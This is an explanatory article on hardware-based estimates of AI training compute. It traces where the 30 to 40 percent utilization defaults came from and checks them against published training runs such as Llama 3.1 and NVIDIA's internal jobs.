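# Default utilization assumptions and error bars in hardware-based estimates of AI training compute

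## What does a hardware-based compute estimate multiply together?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models built years apart, and legislators have begun to base legal duties on it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers seldom publish the figure, so others have to estimate it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this, one based on the model's size and the amount of data it processed, and the other based on the hardware used to train it. Outsiders fall back on the hardware method when a company keeps its model's details secret but some information about its computing cluster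 is known.

A hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers: the number of chips used, the training time, each chip's peak speed, and the utilization rate, which is the share of that peak speed the chips achieved. The utilization rate is usually the hardest of the four to find. Estimators who lack it assume a default value, commonly 0.3 or 0.4.

### Units, peak speed and the formula

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, though many authors write "FLOPS" for both. Because training compute totals are so large, people write them in e-notation, where 8.1e21 means 8.1 × 10^21. Chips usually combine a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, counts this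 instruction as two FLOP because chip makers do the same when they state a chip's speed. Some software tools count it as one, so mixing the two conventions introduces a factor-of-two error.

Peak speed is the highest FLOP/s on a chip's data sheet, calculated from the chip's design rather than measured on a real workload. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculate it for NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many developers have used for training. The chip has 132 processing blocks, each block can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle in a 16-bit format, and the circuits that do this work run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives 989e12 FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s.

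A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which is the precision in which it stores and handles each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses eight. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, so the H100's peak rises to 1,978 TFLOP/s when it uses FP8 instead of a 16-bit format. Each chip therefore has several peak speeds, and the newest generations have more of them. An estimator has to pick the one that matches the training run.

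In its data sheets, NVIDIA often quotes speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half of the numbers in the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. On that assumption, it advertises 360e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on low-precision training, halves this figure and divides it by 72 to get the 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU available to ordinary training. Peak speed here always means the speed without sparsity.

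With those terms in place, the formula is short. In the letters that Erben and colleagues use:

C = N × L × H × U

The training compute C, in FLOP, is the product of the number of chips N, the training time L in seconds, the peak speed H of one chip in FLOP/s, and the utilization rate U, a fraction between 0 and 1. An error in any factor changes the estimate by the same proportion, so doubling the utilization rate doubles the estimate.

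### Image GPT, worked through

Epoch AI's standard example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images the way a language model generates text. OpenAI wrote that it had trained the large version for "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an NVIDIA GPU, and a chip-day is one chip working for one day, so this figure gives N × L directly. The estimate is the same whether OpenAI ran 250 chips for ten days or 100 chips for 25.

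OpenAI did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed FP16, because a large company training a big model in 2020 had both the motive and the engineers to use the faster format. The V100's peak speed in FP16 is 125 TFLOP/s. The sum then runs:

- 2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day = 2.16e8 chip-seconds
- 2.16e8 chip-seconds × 125e12 FLOP/s = 2.7e22 FLOP, if the chips had run at peak speed throughout
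- 2.7e22 FLOP × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Epoch AI chose the 0.3 by judgement rather than measuring it on this run. Its usual range was 30 to 40 percent, and it took the bottom of the range because the V100 reaches 125 TFLOP/s only on its tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication that need a model with suitable dimensions to keep them fully used. With 0.4, the same calculation gives 1.08e22 FLOP, a third more compute for the same chips and days.

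The choice of number format can matter more than the choice of utilization rate. MedBERT's developers trained it on a single V100 for a week, but reported neither the arithmetic precision nor whether they had used the tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, says these missing details could change the compute estimate by up to a factor of four.

### Why chips fall short of their peak

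A chip reaches its peak speed only if every arithmetic circuit has new numbers to work on in every clock cycle, which does not happen in training. Memory delivers numbers more slowly than the circuits can process them, and chip designers have improved memory more slowly than arithmetic, so the circuits sit idle part of the time. Large models also have to be spread over many chips, which exchange intermediate results across links that are slower still. Parts of each chip are idle when some steps cannot begin until others have finished, and whole clusters stop when a component fails. Awkwardly sized matrices in the model also leave some circuits with nothing useful to do.

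### What "utilization" can mean

Engineers use "utilization" for several quantities, which can differ by a factor of two or more on the same machine in the same hour.

The one that fits the formula best is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. It counts only the operations that the model itself requires. Training consists of a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of its parameters, the numbers that it learns. MFU is the rate at which a chip gets through that required work, divided by peak speed:

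MFU = (tokens per second per chip × FLOP required per token) ÷ peak speed

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the convention from Google's 2022 PaLM paper, which calculates FLOP per token as six times the number of parameters plus a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. The attention term is 12 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × sequence length. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* applies a version of this to a model with 8 billion parameters and sequences of 8,192 tokens, and gets 57.9e9 FLOP per token. If a GPU with a peak speed of 2,500 TFLOP/s processed 10,000 of these tokens per second, its MFU would be about 23 percent.

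MFU is only as accurate as the formula used to calculate it. In that example the attention term makes up 22 percent of the count. Reflection, an AI developer, left attention out when it reported the MFU of its Beam model, because Beam attends only within each document and the term came to about 2 percent. That omission is harmless, but other mistakes can greatly inflate MFU. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found a job on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54 percent, which was too high because the training software assumed that part of the model used much larger matrices than it did. After they corrected the count, the MFU was 18 percent.

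A second family of figures counts everything the chip executes, including operations the model doesn't strictly need. The largest extra is usually recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If a forward pass takes F operations, a normal training step takes 3F and a step with full recomputation takes about 4F. Pedersen and colleagues describe a video-generation model trained on 256 GPUs with a reported MFU of 26 percent, while counters on the chips showed 34 percent. Adding the recomputed operations to the numerator raised the MFU figure from 26 to 33 percent.

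Padding also adds operations, because chips multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill the leftover space with zeros, which they then multiply like any other number. For large, well-shaped matrices, the same team measured 2 to 3 percent additional operations on average. For very small ones the overhead could exceed 50 percent, though large models rarely use matrices that small. Both figures in the video example are correct, since the formula yields the arithmetic the model required with 0.26 and roughly the arithmetic the chips carried out with 0.33. An estimator should therefore know which of the two a published rate refers to.

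The "GPU utilization" percentage in monitoring tools does not belong in the formula. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in which one or more kernels, meaning programs on the GPU, were running. A chip that spent the whole second waiting for data inside a running program would show 100 percent. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured both quantities in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. When they fed the chips one text at a time, MFU was around 1 percent, while the NVIDIA monitoring tools showed 40 to 55 percent. With 128 texts at a time, MFU reached 28 to 44 percent, depending on the chip, and the monitoring figure had levelled off near 90 percent. Using 0.9 in the formula at that setting would overstate the compute two- to threefold. On the one AMD chip in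 the study, the monitor showed 100 percent in every setting. These were single chips with no network between them, so the MFU values are a poor guide to large training runs, but they show how far the two measures can differ.

Step-level utilization covers only the periods when training steps are running, while whole-run utilization averages over all the chip-hours charged to the run, including crashes, restarts and repeated work. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days. In steady running, the MFU was 21 percent, measured against the BF16 peak speed. The job had to recover from 103 interruptions, and the slow return to speed after each one (a median of 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of the normal rate) lowered the average over all executed steps to 18 percent. Both are step-level figures. Reflection also reports that the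 steps kept in the final model took up 77 percent of the 21.9 days. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.77 gives a whole-run utilization of about 14 percent.

The whole-run figure also depends on which days are counted. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days, and excluding those days raises the figure to about 15 percent. L and U have to cover the same time. Calendar time from the first day of training to the last needs a whole-run rate, while a log of hours spent on actual training steps needs a step-level rate. Multiplying Beam's step-level rate of 21 percent by its 21.9 calendar days would overstate the compute by half. H and U also have to match. A rate measured against the BF16 peak has to be multiplied by the BF16 peak, and a utilization rate reported without its number format is hard to use.

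### Counting the operations instead

The alternative is to count operations, which requires no information about chips. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the number of operations per parameter per token, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. The formula leaves out attention, but this usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8e25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever the parameter and token counts are public, because the hardware method typically requires an assumption about utilization. For models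 where Epoch AI could apply both methods, the estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

The two methods are not fully independent, because calculating MFU requires knowing how many operations each token takes. When a model's size and training data are secret, outsiders cannot calculate its MFU and have to use a figure from models whose developers disclosed more.

An advantage of the hardware method is that it covers everything the chips were doing. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and according to Erben and colleagues it used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search for each move and about 1e11 to learn from it. Multiplying six by parameters and data would count the learning but miss the search, which was more than 99 percent of the compute. Multiplying chips by time would count both, along with anything else running on the cluster.

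## Where did the 30 to 40 percent defaults come from?

Epoch AI used a utilization rate of 0.3, from a range of 30 to 40 percent, to estimate the training compute of Image GPT. That range comes from three documents published between 2018 and 2022: an OpenAI article, a draft report on AI timelines, and Epoch AI's own guide to estimating compute. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote the OpenAI article, and each later advised on one of the other two documents, so the three documents' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

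### OpenAI's one-third rule

Amodei and Hernandez wrote *AI and Compute* for OpenAI in 2018 to show how fast the computation behind leading AI systems was growing. For most systems on their chart, they counted operations from the published description of the model. For the rest, they made hardware-based estimates, typically assuming 33 percent utilization for GPUs and 17 percent for CPUs, "based on our own experience". When they knew more about a system, because they had spoken to the researchers or because OpenAI had done the work, they used that information instead. None of their published examples uses the CPU figure.

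The GPU figure is easier to check, because they published both calculations for five systems. Dividing the operation count by chips × time × peak speed gives the utilization that each run must have achieved:

| System | Operations counted (FLOP) | Chips × time × peak speed (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 4.9e17 | 1.5e18 | 32% |
| VGG (image recognition) | 8.5e18 | 2.6e19 | 32% |
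| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3e18 | 2.4e19 | 30% |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 2.5e19 | 4.1e19 | 61% |
| Neural Architecture Search | 1.9e21 | 8.1e21 | 24% |

These rates are relative to FP32 peak speeds, since FP32 was the usual format at the time. They cover the whole training time, so they are closer to whole-run than step-level utilization. Three of the five are close to one third, but one of those, Seq2Seq, is doubtful. Its row uses the total that OpenAI printed, but the inputs printed beside it multiply to 1.1e19, which would imply 46 percent. For DeepSpeech2, OpenAI assumed 50 percent instead of its usual figure, which was still too low.

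The rule had some support, but only from a few systems that were very different from modern language models. The largest of the five used 800 GPUs to train 12,800 separate small networks, which took far less communication between chips than training one large model across all 800 would have.

A rough rule was good enough for Amodei and Hernandez's chart, which showed a 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. They aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, and warned that the GPU-time method "can easily be off by a factor of 2 or occasionally more". Some of their other guesses were much looser than the utilization rate. For one translation system, the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version but had gone through it once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times more compute. They used the geometric mean,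 about 32. The difference between 33 and 45 percent utilization isn't visible on a chart like that, but it matters more when someone applies the same rule to a single model.

### Cotra's 10 and 25 percent

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. She wrote the draft report while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Such a forecast depends on utilization because a developer gets only part of the peak speed of the chips it buys.

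According to Epoch AI, the appendices to Cotra's report assume 10 percent utilization for a developer who "doesn't optimize hard" and 25 percent for a large project that does try, both subjective estimates. But Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the same forecast, gives Cotra's assumption as about one third. The two accounts may describe different passages or versions, because Cotra split the report over several linked documents and called it a work in progress that she might edit substantially.

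A threefold error in utilization would hardly have changed the forecast. In the part of Cotra's report that scaled up existing neural networks, the median estimates of the compute required spanned seven orders of magnitude, from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, depending on the length of the task the model had to learn.

Amodei was one of Cotra's two technical advisors, though Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own. Her figures and OpenAI's both came from experience and judgement, and neither she nor OpenAI published a set of measurements to derive them from.

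### The 2022 recommendation and its evidence

Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and their co-authors turned these scattered assumptions into a standard. Their 2022 guide for Epoch AI, which they described as "largely based on AI and Compute", suggested a utilization rate of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks. They said at the time that they were uncertain which rate was best.

Three of the entries in the guide's list of evidence for the two values are opinions. Two are the OpenAI and Cotra figures, and the third is a suggestion from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, that about 40 percent was achievable when training large language models on A100s, the NVIDIA chips that succeeded the V100. Biderman had experience with such runs, but a typical run may fall short of the rate a competent team can achieve. Biderman and Hernandez both answered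 questions about utilization for the guide, according to its acknowledgements.

The entry of 30 to 75 percent for single GPUs comes from Marius Hobbhahn, one of the guide's co-authors. Hobbhahn ran 13 image-recognition networks on a Tesla P100, the GPU that Google's Colab notebook service supplied. Most reached 30 to 75 percent utilization. Two, MobileNet and EfficientNet, measured around 4 percent, which Hobbhahn attributed to the profiler, the software that counts operations while a program runs.

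Profiler problems affected all the measurements. Most profilers could count only the forward pass, and the NVIDIA tool that also covered the backward pass counted a single operation in one network 16 times. Hobbhahn removed the duplicates but could not restore operations that the tool had missed. The results also depend on his belief that PyTorch, the training software, had switched the arithmetic from FP32 to FP16. If it had stayed in FP32, every rate would double and the highest would exceed 100 percent. Hobbhahn said he was new to this kind of measurement and might have made mistakes. Even if the numbers are right, they range from 30 to 75 percent, which is no particular reason to choose 40.

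The evidence on large models is better. The guide gives 43 to 52 percent for *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021). Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's software for training language models on many chips. On 3,072 A100s, a model with a trillion parameters ran at 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 52 percent of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s. A model with 18 billion parameters ran at 135 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 43 percent.

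Narayanan and colleagues studied how to divide a model among chips to make training as fast as possible, and they found that a poor division could halve the speed. A default based on their results would suit developers who put the same effort into optimizing speed. They timed training steps but did not complete a run, which they estimated would take about three months for the trillion-parameter model. Their 52 percent is therefore a step-level figure.

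The Megatron-LM figures also include recomputation. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* recalculates the MFU of the 18-billion-parameter run as 34 percent instead of 43, and a run with 39 billion parameters comes out at about the same. The difference is in the number of FLOP counted per parameter per token. The Megatron-LM speeds correspond to eight, which is the count with full recomputation, while MFU uses the standard six plus an attention term. Three quarters of 43 percent is 32 percent, and the attention term brings it up to 34. The same conversion would turn the 52 percent for the trillion-parameter model into about 39. For estimating the compute that the model required, this entry is therefore roughly 34 to 39 percent.

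Two of the highest entries come from Google. GSPMD, Google's software for dividing a model's calculations among many chips, reportedly reached 62 percent. Google then used it to train LaMDA, a conversational language model, at 56.5 percent. The guide remarks that rates above 50 percent might have been hard to reach for language models on many GPUs before 2021, then cites both figures as signs that the best laboratories were improving rapidly. It recommended 30 percent for models like LaMDA, but that default would give little more than half of LaMDA's true compute.

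The last entry runs from 25 percent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 39 percent for GShard, a Google translation model with a mixture-of-experts design. Epoch AI took both figures from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study of the energy used in training. Google measured its own models for the study, and OpenAI supplied the V100's measured performance for GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure is the only measurement of a large model on the list below 30 percent, and it comes from the V100, which NVIDIA had already replaced by the time the guide appeared.

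Epoch AI's team chose the recommended values by judgement, not calculation. The six measured figures for large language-processing models (25, 39, 43, 52, 56.5 and 62) average 46 percent, or 43 percent with the Megatron-LM figures converted to MFU. The team had a few numbers that measured different things, some of them from engineers trying to set records, and chose round values towards the low end. That may well have been sensible, since teams that publish their utilization tend to be proud of it, and a run that nobody wrote a paper about probably did worse. But the values deserve no more trust than any other judgement by informed people.

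### Why did large models get the lower value?

The difference between 0.3 and 0.4 came from reasoning about hardware. The memory and link delays that keep chips below their peak speed slow down a large model more than one that fits in a single chip's memory. Heim's appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* had made the same argument a few months earlier, noting that ten 10 TFLOP/s GPUs do not provide 100 TFLOP/s of useful speed because the work never divides perfectly and communication takes time.

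The physical reasoning is right, and Narayanan and colleagues designed their system around the same problem, but it leaves out the people doing the training, who also affect utilization. Large runs are expensive, so companies pay engineers to make them efficient, which they don't do for small experiments. Epoch AI made the same argument elsewhere in the guide, where it advised readers to assume that big companies use the fastest number format and mentioned a few PhD students who had described their approach to efficiency as "I press the train button and wait".

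Cotra's figures were higher for large projects for the same reason, with 25 percent for a large optimized project and 10 percent for a casual one. The 30 to 40 percent defaults instead give large models the lower rate, 30 percent against 40 for small ones. Both effects are real, and the list of evidence does little to show which is stronger. Its highest figures for training on many chips, 52, 56.5 and 62 percent, all come from large models or the software for training them, but GPT-3, also a large model, had a figure of only 25 percent.

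### What estimators do now

Epoch AI now gives a range instead of a pair of fixed numbers. The documentation for its model database lists typical utilization for large distributed training runs as around 30 to 50 percent. When a developer has not reported a figure, the staff estimate one "by reference to comparable models from a similar time period".

They also treat the gap as minor. The database's best grade for an estimate, "Confident", means that the true value should have a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the estimate. An estimate that guesses only the utilization rate still gets this grade, because 0.3 to 0.5 is a narrow range by comparison. If the true rate is in that range, guessing its geometric mean, 0.39, gives an error of at most a factor of 1.3.

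Erben and colleagues gave a wider range in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, writing that language model training typically achieves an MFU of 20 to 60 percent. They repeated the range in an annex on how developers should measure their compute. Assuming the geometric midpoint of 35 percent introduces an error of at most a factor of 1.7 if the true MFU is within the range. The European Commission uses 50 percent in the worked examples of its own guidelines.

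Erben and colleagues cite the 2022 guide as their source for 20 to 60 percent, and two of them, Heim and Sevilla, co-wrote it. The guide does not contain that range. Its measured entries for large models run from 25 to 62 percent, so 20 to 60 looks like a rounded version. The guide called its figures utilization rates, and the 2025 study calls them MFU, although the Megatron-LM figures among them include recomputation. The similar ranges in an OpenAI article, an Epoch AI guide and a European study come mostly from one short list of numbers from 2018 to 2022, passed on partly by the same people, and not from three independent sets of measurements.

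### A fixed default or a reference class?

The older practice uses one utilization rate for every run of a given type, while the newer one takes a rate from a reference class of similar runs. The two can differ, as with Image GPT. Read literally, the 2022 rule assigns it a rate of 0.4 because it is not a language model, which gives an estimate of 1.08e22 FLOP.

The closest comparison is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on the same type of chip and released in the same year. With GPT-3's 25 percent utilization, the estimate falls to 6.8e21. The literal rule gives an estimate 1.6 times as high for the same chips and number of days.

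The main argument for a fixed default is consistency. Anyone can see the assumption, replace it and redo the calculation. The estimator can't choose a rate to make a model look bigger or smaller, which matters if the estimate has consequences for the developer. When the purpose is to compare models or measure growth, an error that changes every estimate by the same percentage cancels out. If all the hardware-based estimates on a chart were 40 percent too low, the growth rate calculated from them would be the same.

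That last argument works only if real utilization stays constant, because a fixed default distorts the compute trend when better engineering raises utilization. The evidence in the 2022 guide suggests that utilization rose. GPT-3 was trained at 25 percent utilization and LaMDA, which Google announced the following year, at 56.5 percent. A default of 30 percent for both would make GPT-3's compute estimate 20 percent too high and LaMDA's 47 percent too low, so the ratio between them would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

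A reference class can be updated to reflect such changes. Unlike a default of 30 percent, it also gives the estimator a spread around the central value, so the error bar can be based on data. If five comparable runs achieved between 35 and 50 percent utilization, the estimator has some basis for saying that a sixth probably did too.

Comparable runs are hard to find. The 18-billion-parameter Megatron-LM run from 2021 achieved an MFU of 34 percent on 256 A100s. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper about ByteDance's training system of that name, reports 53 percent for Megatron-LM on the same number of A100s and 65 percent for MegaScale itself. On 3,072 GPUs, it reports 48.7 percent for Megatron-LM. An outsider is most likely to know the chip and the chip count, but MFU can vary by almost a factor of two even when both are the same. Much of that variation depends on software and the shape of the model,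 which a secretive developer does not disclose.

Published utilization rates are also a biased sample. Engineers write papers about training systems when the systems are fast, and they usually report speed in steady running. ByteDance's team was comparing its software with a rival's, so it had an incentive to choose a setting in which its own did well. Few developers publish a figure for the whole run, as Reflection did for Beam, which works out to roughly 14 percent utilization. The average of published rates is therefore probably too high for an ordinary run.

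A reference class also leaves more room for discretion than a fixed default. Two careful people can pick different comparison runs for the same model, get rates that differ by half, and each defend their choice. Listing the runs in the class helps because others can then dispute the choice. For a single important model, a reference class is still worth the effort, since the alternative is a number that someone chose in 2022 for models in general. For a database with hundreds of entries or a chart covering a decade, the fixed default takes less work and is easier to audit, provided that its maintainer revises it as chips and software change.

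## How close are the defaults to what real training runs achieve?

Some developers publish enough about a training run for anyone to work out its utilization rate. The calculation turns the hardware formula around:

U = C ÷ (N × L × H)

C is the operation count, and N × L × H is the number of operations the chips would have performed at peak speed. The result is a whole-run rate if the published GPU-hours include crashes and restarts, and a step-level rate if they don't.

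### Llama 3.1 405B, worked backwards

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and disclosed unusually much about its training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8e25 FLOP, and Meta's model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. The H100's peak speed in BF16, the format that Meta uses for its own MFU figures, is 989 TFLOP/s. The sum is:

- 30.84 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.11e11 chip-seconds
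- 1.11e11 chip-seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s = 1.10e26 FLOP at peak speed
- 3.8e25 ÷ 1.10e26 = 0.35

The defaults do well here. If Meta had published only the GPU-hours, a default of 0.3 would have given an estimate of 3.3e25 FLOP and a default of 0.4 would have given 4.4e25, both within about 16 percent of Meta's own figure.

Meta's paper reports rates above 35 percent. MFU was 43 percent on 8,192 GPUs and 41 percent on 16,384. It fell to 38 percent when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens instead of 8,192. These are step-level rates, so some gap from 35 percent is expected, and nearly all of it can be explained.

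Part of the gap comes from the operation count. The figure of 3.8e25 leaves out attention, but Meta calculated its MFU by the PaLM convention, which includes it. Using the detailed count of 4.06e25 from Erben and colleagues raises the back-calculated rate to 37 percent.

The rest is mostly time when the chips were not training. Meta reported that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time, and 90 percent of 41 percent is 37 percent. The GPU-hours are consistent with this. At the 400 TFLOP/s per GPU that Meta measured on 16,384 GPUs, 4.06e25 FLOP would take 28.2 million GPU-hours, or 91 percent of the hours on the model card.

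In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, about once every three hours, and only 47 of those stops were planned. The GPUs work in step, so one faulty chip can force all of them to restart.

It is less clear how much these failures lowered utilization. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that GPU failures lowered Llama 3's MFU by only about 1 percent, which would leave most of the missing 9 percent to other causes, such as the automated maintenance that interrupted training at least once a day. Some of the missing hours may have gone to post-training, the fine-tuning that follows the main run, since Meta defines the hours on its model card as the total GPU time required for training each model. If so, the main run's utilization was slightly above 37 percent.

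### Other runs with enough detail

The same model card covers two smaller models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. According to the card, Meta trained all three on more than 15 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per parameter per token gives an approximate count of training operations for each.

*Apertus* (2025) describes another 70-billion-parameter model, from a Swiss public project. Its developers calculated that training took 6.74e24 FLOP and logged around 6 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's GH200, whose GPU is from the same generation as the H100 and has nearly the same peak speed.

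The defaults can also be checked against Reflection's Beam, a mixture-of-experts model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.4 billion active parameters, 23.8 trillion training tokens, and a training run of 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Each GPU has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16.

| Model | Chip | Operation count (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Back-calculated utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 3.8e25 | 30.84 million | 35% |
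| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 6.3e24 | 7.0 million | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 7.2e23 | 1.46 million | 14% |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | 6.74e24 | about 6 million | 32% |
| Beam | GB300 | 3.3e24 | 3.2 million | 13% |

Only two of the five runs fall in the 30 to 40 percent range. The rates for the two smaller Llama models are surprising because these models had the same developer and chip as the largest one, and roughly the same amount of data. Counting attention would raise the 8-billion-parameter model's rate only to about 17 percent. Post-training may also take up a larger share of a small model's hours, but Meta doesn't break the hours down, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in rates is real. Applying the 0.3 default to the published hours would still overstate the smallest model's pretraining compute by a factor of about two.

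The utilization rate for Apertus depends on which hours are counted. Its developers call the 6 million GPU-hours an underestimate because the figure omits time lost to failures, downtime, model loading and early performance problems. They estimated that a realistic run, with overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours, which lowers utilization from 32 percent to 21 percent.

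Beam's 13 percent is close to the 14 percent obtained by multiplying the MFU and productive share of time that Reflection published. Rounding explains part of the difference. Reflection stopped the job before the final fifth of the training steps and restarted it with accumulated fixes. The productive share of time then rose from 73 to 92 percent, about Meta's level.

In these three runs, the whole-run rate was roughly two thirds to nine tenths of the rate excluding stoppages. Most older figures are step-level, so this ratio helps in interpreting them. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* calculates an MFU of 49 percent for Meta's first LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, from the speed Meta reported on 2,048 A100s.

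*MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of AI infrastructure, gives an MFU of 46 percent for PaLM, which Google trained on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips. It also gives a utilization rate of 58 percent that counts everything the hardware executed, including recomputation. Using the 58 percent figure by mistake would overstate the compute the model required by about a quarter.

Together with Llama 3.1 405B, these models have step-level MFUs between 38 and 49 percent. Multiplying by two thirds at the low end and nine tenths at the high end gives whole-run rates of about 25 to 44 percent. The 30 to 40 percent defaults are in the middle of that range, so they suit a large dense model when the estimator multiplies by calendar time. They are a little low when the estimator has only a log of productive hours.

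Smaller developers tend to achieve lower utilization. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average MFU of about 21 percent for a language model trained on A100s, with peaks of 31 percent. Its developers needed a compute total to find out which duties they had under the EU's AI Act. They multiplied 250,000 GPU-hours by the peak speed and the utilization they had observed in each phase, and got 5.7e22 FLOP. The 0.3 default would have given 8.4e22. The difference did not matter in this case, because the Act's threshold was more than a hundred times higher than either total.

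Errors in the estimated GPU-hours can also be larger than errors in the utilization rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to the Swiss model, reports about 2 million logged GPU-hours for its main training stages, while the project's total allocation was 9 million. The logged figure excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments and idle time. Someone who knew only the allocation would overestimate the compute used in the logged stages by a factor of 4.5, even with the correct utilization rate.

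### NVIDIA's 608 training jobs

All the runs so far are ones that a developer chose to write about. Pedersen and colleagues instead collected 608 training jobs that one internal research group at NVIDIA ran on H100s between August 27 and September 10, 2025. The group's 26 users ran 80 different configurations on 8 to 5,888 GPUs, all with the Megatron-LM software.

Each job's MFU is the operation count that Megatron-LM reported, as a share of the operations the hardware could have done at its BF16 peak speed during the training loop. The mean was 25.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. A job one standard deviation below the mean would have an MFU of about 14 percent, less than half the 0.3 default.

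| GPUs | Jobs | Mean MFU (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 28.7% ± 6.9 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% ± 3.3 |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% ± 2.5 |
| 128 | 48 | 24.3% ± 8.7 |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% ± 12.6 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% ± 16.3 |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% ± 5.6 |
| 736 | 11 | 24.2% ± 0.4 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% ± 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% ± 9.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% ± 3.7 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% ± 0.1 |

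The number of GPUs is a poor guide to the utilization rate. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35 percent and jobs on 768 averaged 17 percent. At some sizes the rates barely vary, especially among the nine largest jobs, which suggests that one person was running nearly the same job repeatedly. The 608 jobs therefore amount to fewer than 608 independent observations, and the average for any one size may reflect a single model.

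The 40 percent figure for 288 GPUs is too high because it includes the miscounted job whose MFU fell from 54 to 18 percent on correction. That job's model, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts design, compressed its data from 2,048 dimensions to 512 before passing it to the experts, and Megatron-LM's count left out this step.

Pedersen and colleagues noticed the mistake because they had a second measurement. NVIDIA's chips record their clock speed and how often their matrix circuits are busy, and by these counters, the job's utilization was 26 percent.

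Megatron-LM also made a counting error in models that mix several kinds of layer. It counted every layer as an ordinary one, so a job with a counter reading of 16 percent reported an MFU of 25 percent. The two errors affected 82 of the 608 jobs. Removing the whole 288-GPU row lowers the table's mean from 25.1 to 23.3 percent.

The job-level study grew out of a broader review of NVIDIA's internal clusters, in which training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35 to 50 percent as the range considered healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their MFU, so the MFU of the rest was unknown. Still, NVIDIA makes both the chips and the training software, and its average was well below the defaults that outsiders apply to everyone else.

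### Are research jobs the right comparison?

Outsiders mostly want to estimate the compute of finished, expensive models, but most of the 608 jobs were not for such models. Researchers trying out new designs have little reason to optimize a job they may run only once.

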